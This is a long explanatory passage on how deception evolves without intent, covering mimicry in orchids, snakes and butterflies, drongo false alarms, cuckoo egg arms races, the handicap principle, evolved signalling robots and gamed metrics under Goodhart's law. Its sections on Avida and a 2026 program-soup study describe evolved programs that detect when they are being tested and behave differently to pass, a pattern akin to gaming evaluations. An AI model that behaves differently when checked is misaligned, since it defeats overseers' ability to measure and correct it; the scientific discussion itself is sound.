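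The main weakness of the orchid evidence is that nobody watched the scent evolve, so biologists reconstruct its history from living species. Waterproofing is a poor explanation for the large amounts of alkenes in *Ophrys*, because related orchids get by with traces of them and alkenes generally make a wax layer more permeable. If the alkenes were there for waterproofing and attracted bees by accident, there would also be no reason for their proportions to match those of the local female bee. The mistakes of male bees explain both the amounts and the match, which is good evidence for the possibility claim.

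## Why does selection keep many signals honest?

An insect with black and yellow stripes can usually sting, and a bird that gives an alarm call has usually seen a predator. Biologists call such signals honest, meaning only that they are reliable, whether or not the sender intends anything by them. Honest signals pose a problem for the regularity claim because a harmless fly would probably live longer if it looked like a wasp, and a weak male would get more mates if he looked strong, yet most flies don't look like wasps and many weak males look weak.

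Mistakes usually harm receivers, so selection acts on receivers too. A predator, a rival or a foster parent can become harder to fool, or stop responding to a signal altogether. How far deception can spread depends largely on when these changes benefit the receiver.

### The receiver's condition

Suppose a bird keeps meeting insects that look like wasps. A share p of them are harmless mimics, and the rest, 1 − p, are real wasps. A mimic is a meal worth b to the bird, and attacking a wasp costs it c. If the bird can't tell them apart, an attack brings on average

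p × b − (1 − p) × c

and leaving the insect alone brings nothing. Attacking therefore pays when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which is the same as

p > c / (b + c)

If a meal is worth 1 to the bird and a sting is worth −4, the bird does better to avoid striped insects as long as fewer than 80 per cent of them are mimics, or just under four mimics for every wasp. An attack leaves the bird 0.5 worse off on average if 70 per cent are mimics (0.7 − 1.2), and 0.5 better off if 90 per cent are (0.9 − 0.4). The limit falls to 50 per cent if a sting is only as bad as a missed meal, and rises to 99 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

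This is a simplification. The limit is higher for a bird with plenty of other food, because it has better uses for its time. The bird also has to learn p, and one that avoids everything striped will not notice if the wasps disappear.

Most mimics are also imperfect, so a bird can do better than treat all striped insects alike. *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection* (Kikuchi and Pfennig, 2013) describes the bird's choice using signal detection theory, the mathematics of making decisions on unreliable evidence. The bird's best policy is to set a threshold somewhere between the typical mimic and the typical model, and to attack whatever falls on the mimic's side. The best threshold depends on how much harm the bird suffers from attacking a model, how much it gains from eating a mimic, and how common each is.

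For example, suppose that half the mimics have a visible flaw, such as a missing stripe, and that one real wasp in 20 has it too. Among 100 mimics and 100 wasps, 55 insects have the flaw, and 50 of those (91 per cent) are mimics. A bird that should attack only when the chance of a mimic is at least 80 per cent should therefore attack flawed insects and spare the rest. Among 40 mimics and 160 wasps, 28 insects have the flaw, and only 20 of those (71 per cent) are mimics, so the bird should spare them all. A mimic therefore needs to be a good copy only where wasps are scarcer.

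Selection can therefore stop improving a mimic long before it is a perfect copy. Sherratt (2002), in *The evolution of imperfect mimicry*, found that this happens when the model is very harmful to attack, the mimic is a poor meal or the mimic is relatively rare. Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested the effect of harm on 30 people, who scored points by "attacking" harmless patterns on a screen. Attacking a harmful pattern lost a point and set off a wristband, which gave some players a mild electric shock and others only a vibration. Players who risked a shock avoided attacking cruder mimics than the other players did. The players were people who knew the rules, and earlier experiments with birds had given mixed results, possibly because a bitter taste is too small a penalty.

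### Coral snakes and rarity

Coral snakes are useful for testing the receiver's condition because a predator that mistakes one for a harmless snake can die. The eastern coral snake of the southeastern United States is dangerously venomous and has red, yellow and black rings. The harmless scarlet kingsnake has similar rings, and its range extends well north of the coral snake's. If the rings protect the kingsnake only because predators mistake it for a coral snake, they should stop working where there are no coral snakes.

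David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig tested this by leaving about 1,200 plasticine snakes, some ringed and others striped or plain brown, at 40 sites in Arizona and the Carolinas. Foxes, coyotes, raccoons and bears left tooth marks in them. UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) reports that attacks on the ringed snakes increased gradually towards the north and at higher altitudes, as coral snakes became rarer. Karin Pfennig scored the bites without knowing where each replica had been, according to the University of North Carolina's magazine Endeavors, so expectations can't have influenced the count.

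Predators probably don't learn to avoid coral snakes from experience, since a bite would probably kill them. Selection can produce the same caution without any learning. Where coral snakes live, predators that attack ringed snakes tend to die, and more cautious predators leave more offspring. Where there are no coral snakes, predators that attack ringed snakes get a meal.

Harper and Pfennig (2007), in *Mimicry on the edge*, compared two places where both snakes occur. Museum and published records suggest an average of 2.6 coral snakes for each kingsnake in Florida counties, but only 0.4 in North Carolina, at the edge of the coral snake's range. The North Carolina kingsnakes were the better mimics. In each state, they then set out 100 replicas that were good copies of the coral snake, 100 that were poor copies and 100 that were plain brown.

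In North Carolina, predators attacked 21 replicas. On average, good copies received 12.5 per cent of the attacks at a site, poor copies 41 per cent and brown snakes 47 per cent. In Florida, good and poor copies fared equally well. These results match the prediction from the example of the flawed wasps. They also show that mimics can outnumber a deadly model and still benefit from the resemblance. The Florida result is weak, however, because predators there attacked only nine replicas, and museum collections are a rough guide to how many snakes live in the wild.

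A butterfly experiment found a similar dependence on rarity. Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, put out 500 paper copies of a probably distasteful butterfly (the model) and 500 of its mimic at each of two sites. In Costa Rica, where the two species are about equally common, birds attacked 56 mimics and 30 models. In Ecuador, where the model is much more common than the mimic, they attacked nine mimics and ten models. The Costa Rican birds could evidently see the slight difference between the two species. The birds in Ecuador either couldn't see it or had less reason to act on it, though 19 attacks are too few to be sure.

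The same effect can maintain several appearances in one population. Turtle-headed sea snakes near Nouméa, New Caledonia, may be black, banded or something in between. *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population* (Shine, Brown and Goiran, 2022) reports 18 years of surveys in which more newcomers of each colour type appeared in years when that type was unusually rare. The researchers attribute this to mimicry, but they did not manipulate the snakes' colours or numbers.

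The regularity claim also needs evidence from species that never became mimics. Davis Rabosky, Cox and colleagues (2016) included these species in *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes*, which compared all the snake species of the Americas. As the title indicates, the presence of coral snakes helps predict where mimicry evolves. That supports a version of the regularity claim, at least for snakes with such a dangerous model to copy.

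### Manipulation, shared interests and cost

Among animals of the same species, the puzzle is more often why deception is limited. In 1978 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that signals are mainly a means of manipulation. Selection favours senders that get others to do what benefits the sender, and accuracy matters only if it helps them do that. In 1984 they gave receivers a larger role, arguing that selection also favours animals that can predict what others will do from whatever gives them away. On this view, senders and receivers are in a contest that may continue without either side winning.

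Signallers have less reason to deceive when they and their receivers want the same outcome. A sentry whose companions are also its young, for example, gains little from false alarms. Receivers may also use past cooperation to judge whom to believe. Siberian jays live in groups and call when they see a perched predator, but intruding neighbours sometimes give the same call to scare a group off its food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded calls to breeding jays. The jays fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger.

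Interests differ more sharply in courtship, where every male gains if females think well of him. In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that a peacock's train is believable because it is a burden. He called this the handicap principle, and later extended it to all signals, which he thought had to be burdensome, even wasteful, to be reliable. Many biologists were sceptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical analysis in which honest signals evolved because increasing a display harmed low-quality males more than high-quality ones. Grafen argued that this vindicated Zahavi.

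Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that Grafen's analysis did not vindicate that principle. His analysis depends on the difference between how much fitness a good male loses by signalling and how much a poor one would lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that displaying gains any male 3 units of fitness, and he displays if he would lose less than that by doing so.

| Cost to a strong male | Cost to a weak male | Who displays | Is the display honest? |
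|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Both | No |
| 1 | 5 | Strong males only | Yes |
| 0 | 5 | Strong males only | Yes |

In the first row, the display is a heavy burden but gives females no information. In the last row, it is no burden to the males that use it and is completely reliable, because weak males would lose by copying them. A burden on the males that display is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty. Unequal benefits can also keep a display honest, for instance if a weak male gains too little from it to make up for even a small burden.

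Penn and Számadó also separate two of Zahavi's ideas that readers tend to merge. In 1975 he proposed that waste itself guarantees honesty. In 1977 he suggested that males adjust their displays to what their condition allows. Grafen's analysis supports the second idea, in which selection favours males that use their resources efficiently, so nothing is wasted. Penn and Számadó conclude that the handicap principle has no theoretical or empirical support and should be retired. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) develops the alternative.

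This dispute is partly about names, since many biologists who write "handicap" probably mean Grafen's condition. But the two accounts lead researchers to measure different things. If waste guarantees honesty, they should look for signals that are a heavy burden on the animals that give them. If trade-offs guarantee it, they need to know what would happen to an animal that cheated, which is hard to observe where cheating doesn't benefit the cheater and few animals try it.

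### Bluffing mantis shrimps

Rivals can make cheating risky by testing a signal. Mantis shrimps fight over cavities in shallow tropical waters, and their blows can break the shells of crabs. They threaten rivals by spreading their forelimbs, and they rely on this display most just after moulting, when they are too soft to fight.

Roy Caldwell and Rick Steger first noticed the bluff, and Eldridge Adams then watched hundreds of confrontations in Panama. According to a news release from the University of Rochester, threats from soft animals often drove opponents away, even though the bluffers "would be readily killed in a fight". Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons proved with a game-theory analysis that such bluffing can be stable, although many biologists had thought rivals would learn or evolve to ignore all threats. They did not show that their analysis explains these particular animals.

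The receiver's condition makes the result less surprising. An intruder that challenges an owner wins the cavity if the owner is bluffing, but gets hit if the owner's shell is hard. If winning the cavity is worth 1 and being hit is worth −4, challenging is worthwhile on average only when more than 80 per cent of threats are bluffs. Bluffs are unlikely to become that common, because a bluffer becomes dangerous once its shell hardens, and its threats are then honest.

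Suppose a bluffer gains 1 by keeping its cavity if its opponent leaves, and loses 4 if the opponent attacks. Bluffing then benefits the bluffer on average as long as opponents attack less than a fifth of the time. Attacks can limit bluffing without eliminating it, because each one also puts the attacker at risk.

Mantis shrimps may have better evidence of an opponent's fighting ability than its threat. In a related Caribbean species, opponents assess a coloured spot during contests, and animals with darker spots strike more effectively. *Differences in signal contrast and camouflage among different colour variations* suggests that diet may affect both the pigment and the strike, which would make the spot hard to fake.

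### Drongos that change their calls

A sender can also delay the receiver's response by varying the trick. The fork-tailed drongo, a black bird of the Kalahari Desert, follows foraging pied babblers and meerkats and gives alarm calls when it sees a predator. The other animals flee to cover. Sometimes, when one of them has found a large piece of food, the drongo gives a false alarm and takes the food the animal drops. Stolen food makes up 23 per cent of drongos' diet by weight.

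*Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower et al., 2014) describes how the drongos sustain this deception. The researchers observed 688 attempted thefts by 64 drongos. Drongos have been heard giving 51 kinds of false alarm, 45 of which copy other species, and a single bird uses between 9 and 32 kinds of alarm call. When the researchers gave babblers food and then played them recordings, the babblers took longer to resume feeding after a drongo's imitation of a starling's or babbler's alarm than after the drongo's own alarm call.

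In another experiment, 22 babblers heard three alarms, 20 minutes apart. Their response became shorter when all three were the same, but not when the third was different. Wild drongos exploit this. In 151 repeated attempts on the same target, they changed the call about three-quarters of the time. They were more likely to change it after a failure, and after a failure they stole food more often if they changed it than if they didn't.

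As with the scrub-jays, a simple rule such as "if a call fails, try another" could explain what looks like planning, and Flower leaves the mechanism open. The deception lasts partly because a babbler that ignores a real alarm may be eaten, which is far worse than losing a grub now and then. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* treats the false alarms as something babblers have to tolerate to get better protection from predators.

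Babblers could still learn to distrust every call in a drongo's repertoire, or to distrust particular drongos. Tufted capuchin monkeys seem to have another defence. They too give false alarms when competing for food, but Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) note in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* that listeners frequently ignore alarms in that situation. Their study investigated whether the monkeys hear a difference between false and real alarms or discount any alarm given during competition for food.

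### Arms races over eggs

Drongos steal, but they are also victims of the African cuckoo, which lays its eggs in their nests. A drongo that accepts a cuckoo egg may raise a cuckoo instead of its own young. The cuckoo's eggs are extremely good copies of drongo eggs in general. But each female drongo lays eggs that look like one another and differ from other females' eggs, so a cuckoo egg doesn't match the eggs in most nests. *When perfection isn't enough* calls these individual patterns signatures and finds them an effective defence.

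If hosts laid six equally common types of egg, a parasite that copied one type perfectly and chose nests at random would match the host's eggs only one time in six. Rare types would do best because few parasites would match them, and this keeps the eggs varied. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* describes a similar case in the zitting cisticola, a small African warbler whose eggs fall into six types by colour and markings. Clear differences between the types make a foreign egg easier to spot.

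The zitting cisticola is one of several hosts of the cuckoo finch, which also leaves its eggs for other birds to raise. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, put foreign eggs into the nests of three host species. The more varied a species' own eggs were, the less discriminating it was about foreign ones. Varied eggs and careful discrimination are both defences against the parasite, so a species that is strong in one may need less of the other.

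Researchers have also followed part of the race over time. *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* compares the patterns on cuckoo finch eggs with those on the eggs of the tawny-flanked prinia, another host, using one egg from each of 576 clutches laid in Zambia between 1970 and 2020. The parasite's eggs evolved quickly but remained imperfect copies because the prinia's eggs were evolving away from them.

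Wasps have a harder time escaping their mimics than prinias do. Kikuchi and Pfennig point out that a wasp with a new pattern would lose the protection of the old one, because predators wouldn't recognise it. A prinia can benefit at once from laying an unusual egg, because she is the one who has to recognise it.

### Stable deception and its collapse

Deception can last at a steady level when receivers do better to keep responding to a signal than to ignore it. This is usually because the signal is true often enough, or because ignoring a true one would be disastrous. The deceiver's advantage also has to shrink as deceivers become common. If mimics become so common that predators no longer benefit from avoiding them, predators that attack them do well, and the mimics decline again.

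Selection may favour mixtures of honesty and deceit over complete honesty. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) simulated a game in which one animal may be needy or healthy and another decides whether to help it. In the mixed outcome, needy animals always ask for help, healthy ones sometimes do, and the other animal helps only some of the time when asked. The simulated populations reached this partial honesty far more often than honesty maintained by costly signals.

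Receivers may also tolerate deception because a better test takes too much effort. In *Signal categorization by foraging animals depends on ecological diversity*, Kikuchi, Dornhaus and colleagues (2019) had students hunt virtual prey. One trait, such as shape, always separated good prey from bad, while another, such as colour, did so 78 per cent of the time. With only two shapes to learn, the students relied almost entirely on shape. With eight, they relied more on colour and accepted the extra mistakes. A mimic with the right colour would often have fooled them, even though they could have identified it by shape.

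Deception collapses when true signals become too rare, when receivers can easily check for mistakes, or when they gain a test the deceiver can't pass. But the deceptive trait can outlast its usefulness. Pfennig and Mullen (2010), in *Mimics without models*, surveyed 12 well-known cases among North American snakes and butterflies, and in ten of them the mimic also lived outside its model's range. About 60 per cent of the scarlet kingsnake's range has no coral snakes. Predators there attack ringed replicas more often than plain ones, so the pattern puts kingsnakes there at greater risk. It may persist because kingsnakes keep arriving from places where it protects them, or because they spread north within the past 10,000 years and selection has not had time to remove it.

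## Has deception evolved in simulations and robots that cannot intend anything?

Researchers can rerun evolution in simulated robots and self-copying computer programs, which they cannot do with the scent of an orchid. They also know every cause at work, because they set the starting point, the mutation rate and the rule for reproduction. If such a population begins to mislead, although nobody programmed it to and its members are too simple to plan anything, selection must have produced the behaviour. These experiments therefore directly test the claim that selection can produce deception without intent. The main robot experiments date from 2007 and 2009, and some of the work on programs is older.

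### Robots with blue lights

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated small robots looking for food in a three-metre by three-metre arena that also held poison. The food and the poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. It gained a point for each twentieth of a second at the food and lost a point for each twentieth of a second at the poison.

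Each robot could also switch on a ring of blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not directly affect a robot's score. But only eight of the ten robots in a colony could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another off it, so a robot that attracted others to the food might lose points.

A very small neural network controlled each robot. It had ten inputs, which covered the red and blue light in four directions and whether the robot had just touched food or poison. Two outputs drove the robot's tracks and a third controlled the light, and the network calculated each of them as

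output = tanh(w1x1 + w2x2 + … + w10x10)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are adjustable weights, and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The blue light came on when its output was above zero. A robot's genome consisted of its 30 weights and nothing else, which leaves no obvious place for a belief about what other robots believe.

Floreano and colleagues compared four breeding schemes. A colony contained either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and the parents were either the best individuals or all the robots from the best colonies. Each population had 100 colonies and started with random weights. It evolved for 500 generations, with the best 20 per cent of robots or colonies supplying the genes for the next generation. The researchers ran each scheme 20 times with working lights and 20 times with the lights disabled.

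| Members of a colony | Parents of the next generation | Food gathering with lights, compared with no lights |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Better |
| Clones | Best individuals | Better |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Worse |

When each colony was made up of clones and the best colonies supplied the parents, the robots evolved useful signals. In 12 of the 20 runs, they lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light.

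In all 20 runs, unrelated robots selected as individuals tended to light up when they were far from the food, yet in 17 of those runs they still approached blue light. They would have gathered more food without lights.

Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots evolved to follow blue light because it initially helped them find food. In the early generations the robots flashed at random, and those that found food stayed there, so most of the blue light came from around the food. The light was a cue in the biologist's sense, and robots that followed it did better. Once most robots followed blue light, a robot that lit up elsewhere could draw rivals away from the food. Two findings fit this explanation. Robots that the researchers forced to flash at random also evolved to approach blue light, and in the deceptive populations the attraction weakened over the last 200 generations.

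### Why relatedness and the level of selection mattered

The robots, the arena and the lights were the same in all four schemes, so the difference must come from who benefited when a robot helped its neighbours. Biologists usually analyse this with Hamilton's rule, which Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested on simulated foraging robots. The rule is that a behaviour which costs its performer c and gives others b will spread if

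rb − c > 0

where r is the genetic relatedness between them. Suppose, with invented figures, that lighting up at the food costs a robot 5 points through crowding and gives its colony-mates 20 points in total. Among clones r is 1, so the result is 20 − 5, or 15, and helpful lights spread. Among unrelated robots r is 0, the result is −5, and selection favours robots that keep the food to themselves.

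Selecting whole colonies also removes the conflict. If all ten robots become parents or none does, a robot gains nothing by outscoring its colony-mates, and a light signal that raises the colony's total score also helps spread the genes of the robot that sends it. Unrelated robots therefore evolved useful signals under colony selection. Deception evolved only when the robots in a colony were unrelated and were selected individually.

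Living organisms show a similar pattern. In *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, a selection experiment on bacteria, chemical signalling partly broke down as relatedness fell. However, the bacteria in less related populations withheld information by producing less of the signal, rather than giving false information.

### Going dark near the food

The robots' behaviour also raises the question of whether they were deceiving or hiding. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed the unrelated, individually selected robots generation by generation, this time with 33 weights each. They measured how well blue light predicted the direction of the food. Until a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its view from most to least blue and recorded how often the food lay in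 each. If those proportions are p1 to p4, the information in the light is

I = (Hmax − H) / Hmax, where H = −(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + p3 ln p3 + p4 ln p4)

and Hmax is ln 4, or about 1.39. I is 0 when the light is no guide to the food and 1 when it is a perfect one. A value of 0.12 would result, for example, if the food lay in the bluest quarter of the view 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent.

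Information reached 0.12 in generation 16, then fell steeply until about generation 46. From about generation 52, the robots lit up less near the food than near the poison or elsewhere. In comparison runs where the researchers made the robots flash at random, the light stayed informative and the robots stayed strongly attracted to it.

The evolved robots never entirely stopped emitting blue light at the food. As blue light became a less reliable guide to food, robots responded to it less, so lighting up there attracted fewer rivals and did the robot less harm. Selection against this behaviour weakened until it only balanced the mutations that kept reintroducing it. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up at the food, while 11.2 per cent lit up for more than half their time there.

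A robot that turns off its light at the food is withholding information, much like a camouflaged moth that a bird never notices. Mitri and colleagues call this information suppression, although National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* describes it more strongly, as deception. Concealment is fairly easy to evolve on a computer. *Coevolution of Camouflage* (Reynolds, 2023) describes a simulation that can produce well-camouflaged prey even though the predators evolve and learn too.

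A light far from the food is closer to the *Photuris* female's flash, if it persists because it draws rivals away. Colonies with lights performed poorly, which shows that the signalling harmed the group, but not how much an individual gained by misleading others. A more direct test would be to disable one robot's light whenever it is away from the food and see whether its score falls.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers, including some behaviours where the case for deception is stronger. In some robot experiments, robots evolved to treat blue light as a sign of food, and competitors then evolved to show blue light at the poison. Other robots lit up after finding food but drove behind the food source, where their rivals couldn't see the light.

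### Organisms that stopped replicating in a test

Lehman and colleagues also describe Charles Ofria's digital organisms, short programs that copied themselves with occasional errors in Avida, a system he had helped to create. An organism in Avida can earn extra processor time by completing computing tasks, which lets it replicate faster (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013, *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*).

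Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, and faster replication would have confused the results. So he had the system pause at every mutation and measure how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat at first, as he intended, but later started to rise.

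He eventually discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test recorded no replication and the system did not delete them. Back in the main population, they replicated quickly. This behavior presumably spread because lineages that stopped replicating in the test could accumulate improvements that the system deleted from every other lineage.

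In this case the receiver was the test, which wrongly let through mutants it was meant to remove. Halting helps a program that spreads by copying itself only by causing this error. Halting is therefore functional deception, even though the receiver was software with no beliefs.

Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution that the organisms met outside the test, so they could no longer tell when they were being tested. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of not performing it during the test, and if it passed, it could replicate faster afterwards.

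An organism that performs the task with probability q passes one test with probability 1 − q, and passes k independent tests with probability (1 − q)^k. When q is one half, fewer than one organism in a thousand would pass ten tests. Ofria found a better solution. He tracked replication rates along each lineage and deleted any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors, so he no longer had to judge an organism's speed from its behavior in a separate test.

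*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google that produced a similar split in behaviour. It started with about half a million random programs, each 32 bytes long. Programs that passed a mathematical check got more chances to interact with other programs and overwrite them with copies of themselves. When the researchers reduced those chances for programs that took more steps during the check, programs evolved to distinguish the check from ordinary interactions and to run less code during it. Their answers were still correct, so they passed the check legitimately. But the step count would have misled anyone who used it to estimate how much code the programs ran in general.

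### Whether parasitism is deception

In 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a world of self-copying programs. Its only selection pressure was for fast replication, which favoured short programs. Some programs, which Ray called parasites, became very short by losing their copying code and running a neighbour's instead. Other programs evolved immunity, and "hyper-parasites" evolved that took processor time from the parasites.

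The parasite exploits its host, but it is hard to see this as deception. The host has code that others can run, and the parasite runs it. The host doesn't read a signal or mistake the parasite for something else. A tapeworm similarly takes food without giving its host a false impression.

Parasitism comes closer to deception when the host checks what it is helping. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) studied programs that copy one another. A parasite in this system gets copied without copying anything in return. Parasites appeared almost at once, and 12 of the 20 populations died out. In one surviving population, the copiers evolved a check. They handed control to their partner partway through and made a copy only if the partner's code returned control, as another copier's would. New parasites that could pass the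 check soon arose.

These parasites were mutated copiers that had kept the part the check required. At first, their resemblance to copiers was inherited and not an adaptation for fooling them. On Artiga and Paternotte's account, the resemblance would become deceptive only once it persisted because it fooled copiers. The copiers later evolved more checks and nearly eliminated the parasites. With few parasites left, selection no longer maintained the checks, the copiers became simpler, and the parasites returned.

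### Objections to the experiments

The experimenters chose conditions that favoured deception. Floreano and colleagues gave the robots lights, the ability to see them, and a food source too small for all of them. Ofria built a test that rewarded organisms for appearing slow. The experiments still show that deception can evolve without intent, because no one specified what the lights should mean or told the organisms to halt. But they can't show how often such conditions arise elsewhere.

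Selective publication is also a problem. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and published 32 of the 90 submissions, including Ofria's. They don't report how many of his populations evolved to halt or how many never did. The robot experiments are better evidence in this respect because the researchers reported all 20 runs of each scheme.

Simulated evolution can also exploit flaws in the simulator. *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (2026) notes that evolved controllers may depend on regularities that don't hold in a more realistic setting. Floreano and colleagues partly answered this objection by loading evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had.

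The robots' controllers were too small to plan, which supports the claim that deception can evolve without intent. But their small size also makes it harder to draw wider conclusions. The robots could not tell one another apart, so they could not learn to distrust a particular robot as a babbler might learn to distrust a particular drongo. Floreano and colleagues mention reputation as one reason people cooperate with strangers. If the receivers had had better memories, the robots might have signaled more honestly with their lights.

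### When receivers begin to respond

Conflicting interests do not produce deception if receivers ignore the signal. *From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2014) tested this with predators and prey in Avida. Half the prey were born poisonous. The other half were safe to eat, and half of those could evolve to change how they looked to predators. The researchers varied how much of its stored food a predator lost by eating poisonous prey, and ran 30 populations at each level for about 4,200 generations.

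When the poison was weak, predators rarely evolved to avoid poisonous prey, and the potential mimics changed their appearance with no clear trend toward looking poisonous. When the poison was stronger, predators avoided poisonous prey, and the mimics then evolved to look poisonous more often than they evolved any other appearance. As with the robots' blue light, receivers first responded to an informative cue, and deceivers then exploited that response.

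Receivers also gain little from responding to a signal if they can get the same information themselves. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) evolved pairs of simulated robots that shared a genome and a score and could send each other a one-bit signal. In a run where the robots had a compass pointing to the food, signalling disappeared by generation 90. The robots had no conflict of interest, so the run did not test deception, but false signals could not have misled robots that relied on the compass.

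Without the compass, robots evolved signalling in two of three runs in a large arena. Robots that signalled when on the food spent 55 per cent of their time there, compared with 39 per cent for those that never evolved a signal. Three runs are too few to estimate how often signalling evolves. But in one of them selection failed to produce a useful signal even though both robots would have benefited, which is a reason to doubt that it would reliably produce a deceptive one.

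## Why does judging people by a number reward misleading results?

Charles Ofria judged his digital organisms by how fast they replicated in a test, and they evolved to replicate slowly in the test and quickly elsewhere. Schools, firms and governments similarly judge people by whatever is easy to measure, such as exam marks or sales. These numbers are proxies, or stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure, and gaming means raising the proxy without advancing the goal. People, unlike Ofria's organisms, can game a number on purpose, so a misleading number is evidence of deception without intent only if we know something about how the gaming spread.

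### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. Suppose spending has long risen and fallen with the amount of money in bank accounts. A government that wants to restrain spending may try to limit that amount. But banks and their customers can find other ways to hold and lend money, and the amount in bank accounts then becomes a poor guide to spending. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) traces the better-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

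In a 1976 work on assessing planned social change, the psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Goodhart described how a statistical relationship can stop holding, and Campbell added that the activity being measured may also get worse. If the police record fewer burglaries to meet a target, the figures become a worse guide to crime, and the police may also solve fewer burglaries because some go unrecorded. Neither law specifies whether anyone has to intend these effects.

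### Three routes to a gamed number

Sometimes people see the incentive and respond to it. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid for dead rats and later for rats' tails alone, at one cent each. Live rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the scheme ended, people released the worthless rats and the city had more rats than before.

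People can also pick up rewarded habits without meaning to. Suppose a salesman forgets to mention a fee one morning and makes more sales than usual. He may then mention it less often without asking himself why, much as a dog can learn to limp for attention.

An organisation may also keep, promote or copy those who happen to score well. Suppose a firm dismisses the salespeople who sell least each year and has recruits learn from those who sell most. If salespeople who don't mention the fee sell more, after a few years most of the staff won't mention it, even if nobody changed the way they sell.

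People have to notice an incentive to respond to it, but habit and selection can raise a number without anyone trying to raise it. Incentives, habit and selection often work together. For example, one person may invent a trick on purpose, and many others may copy it in good faith because successful people seem to work that way.

People can easily mistake selection for planning. *Optimisation*, an essay on the difference between selected and planned behaviour, gives the example of political extremists who correctly notice that a system works against them but overestimate how much anyone designed it. Changing the measure is one way to tell whether misleading results come from deliberate gaming, habit or selection. Someone who games a number on purpose should stop soon after it no longer benefits them. A habit would probably fade more slowly, and a practice that spread by selection might last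 until the staff had turned over.

### Holmström and Milgrom's model of effort

The standard analysis of the deliberate route is a model that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. An employee divides effort between a task that the employer can measure, t1, and one that it cannot, t2. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus b for each unit of measured work. In the simplest version, the two tasks are equally tiring, so the employee chooses t1 and t2 to make

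b × t1 − C(t1 + t2)

as large as possible, where C is the burden of the total effort. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, because a moderate amount is better than idleness.

For example, let C(t), the burden of doing t units of work, be (t − 10)² / 2. With no bonus, the employee is happiest doing 10 units and does not mind how they are divided, so the employer can ask for 5 of each task. With a bonus of 2 per unit of measured work, the employee keeps working until the next unit adds a burden of 2, which happens at 12 units. Unmeasured work is just as tiring but earns nothing, so all 12 units go into the measured task. The employer sees measured output rise from 5 to 12, while the unmeasured work stops. If the employer needs both tasks done, it does better to pay no bonus.

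The shift is less extreme if the tasks are not interchangeable. Still, the model helps explain why so many firms pay fixed wages. John and colleagues report that later economic models repeatedly show that the easier a measure is to distort, the weaker the bonus should be. They also mention that Lincoln Electric, an American company, paid its typists by the keystroke, and the typists apparently spent their lunch hours tapping a single key.

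An employee who neglects unmeasured work has not necessarily deceived anyone, but an employer who judges the whole job by the measured part will be wrong about how it is going. Holmström and Milgrom's model assumes that the employee knows how the pay works and responds to it, so it cannot show whether gaming would spread among people who never thought about the bonus.

### What high scorers have in common

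To see how selection could spread it, suppose that each employee's score is the sum of two independent parts:

score = quality + gaming

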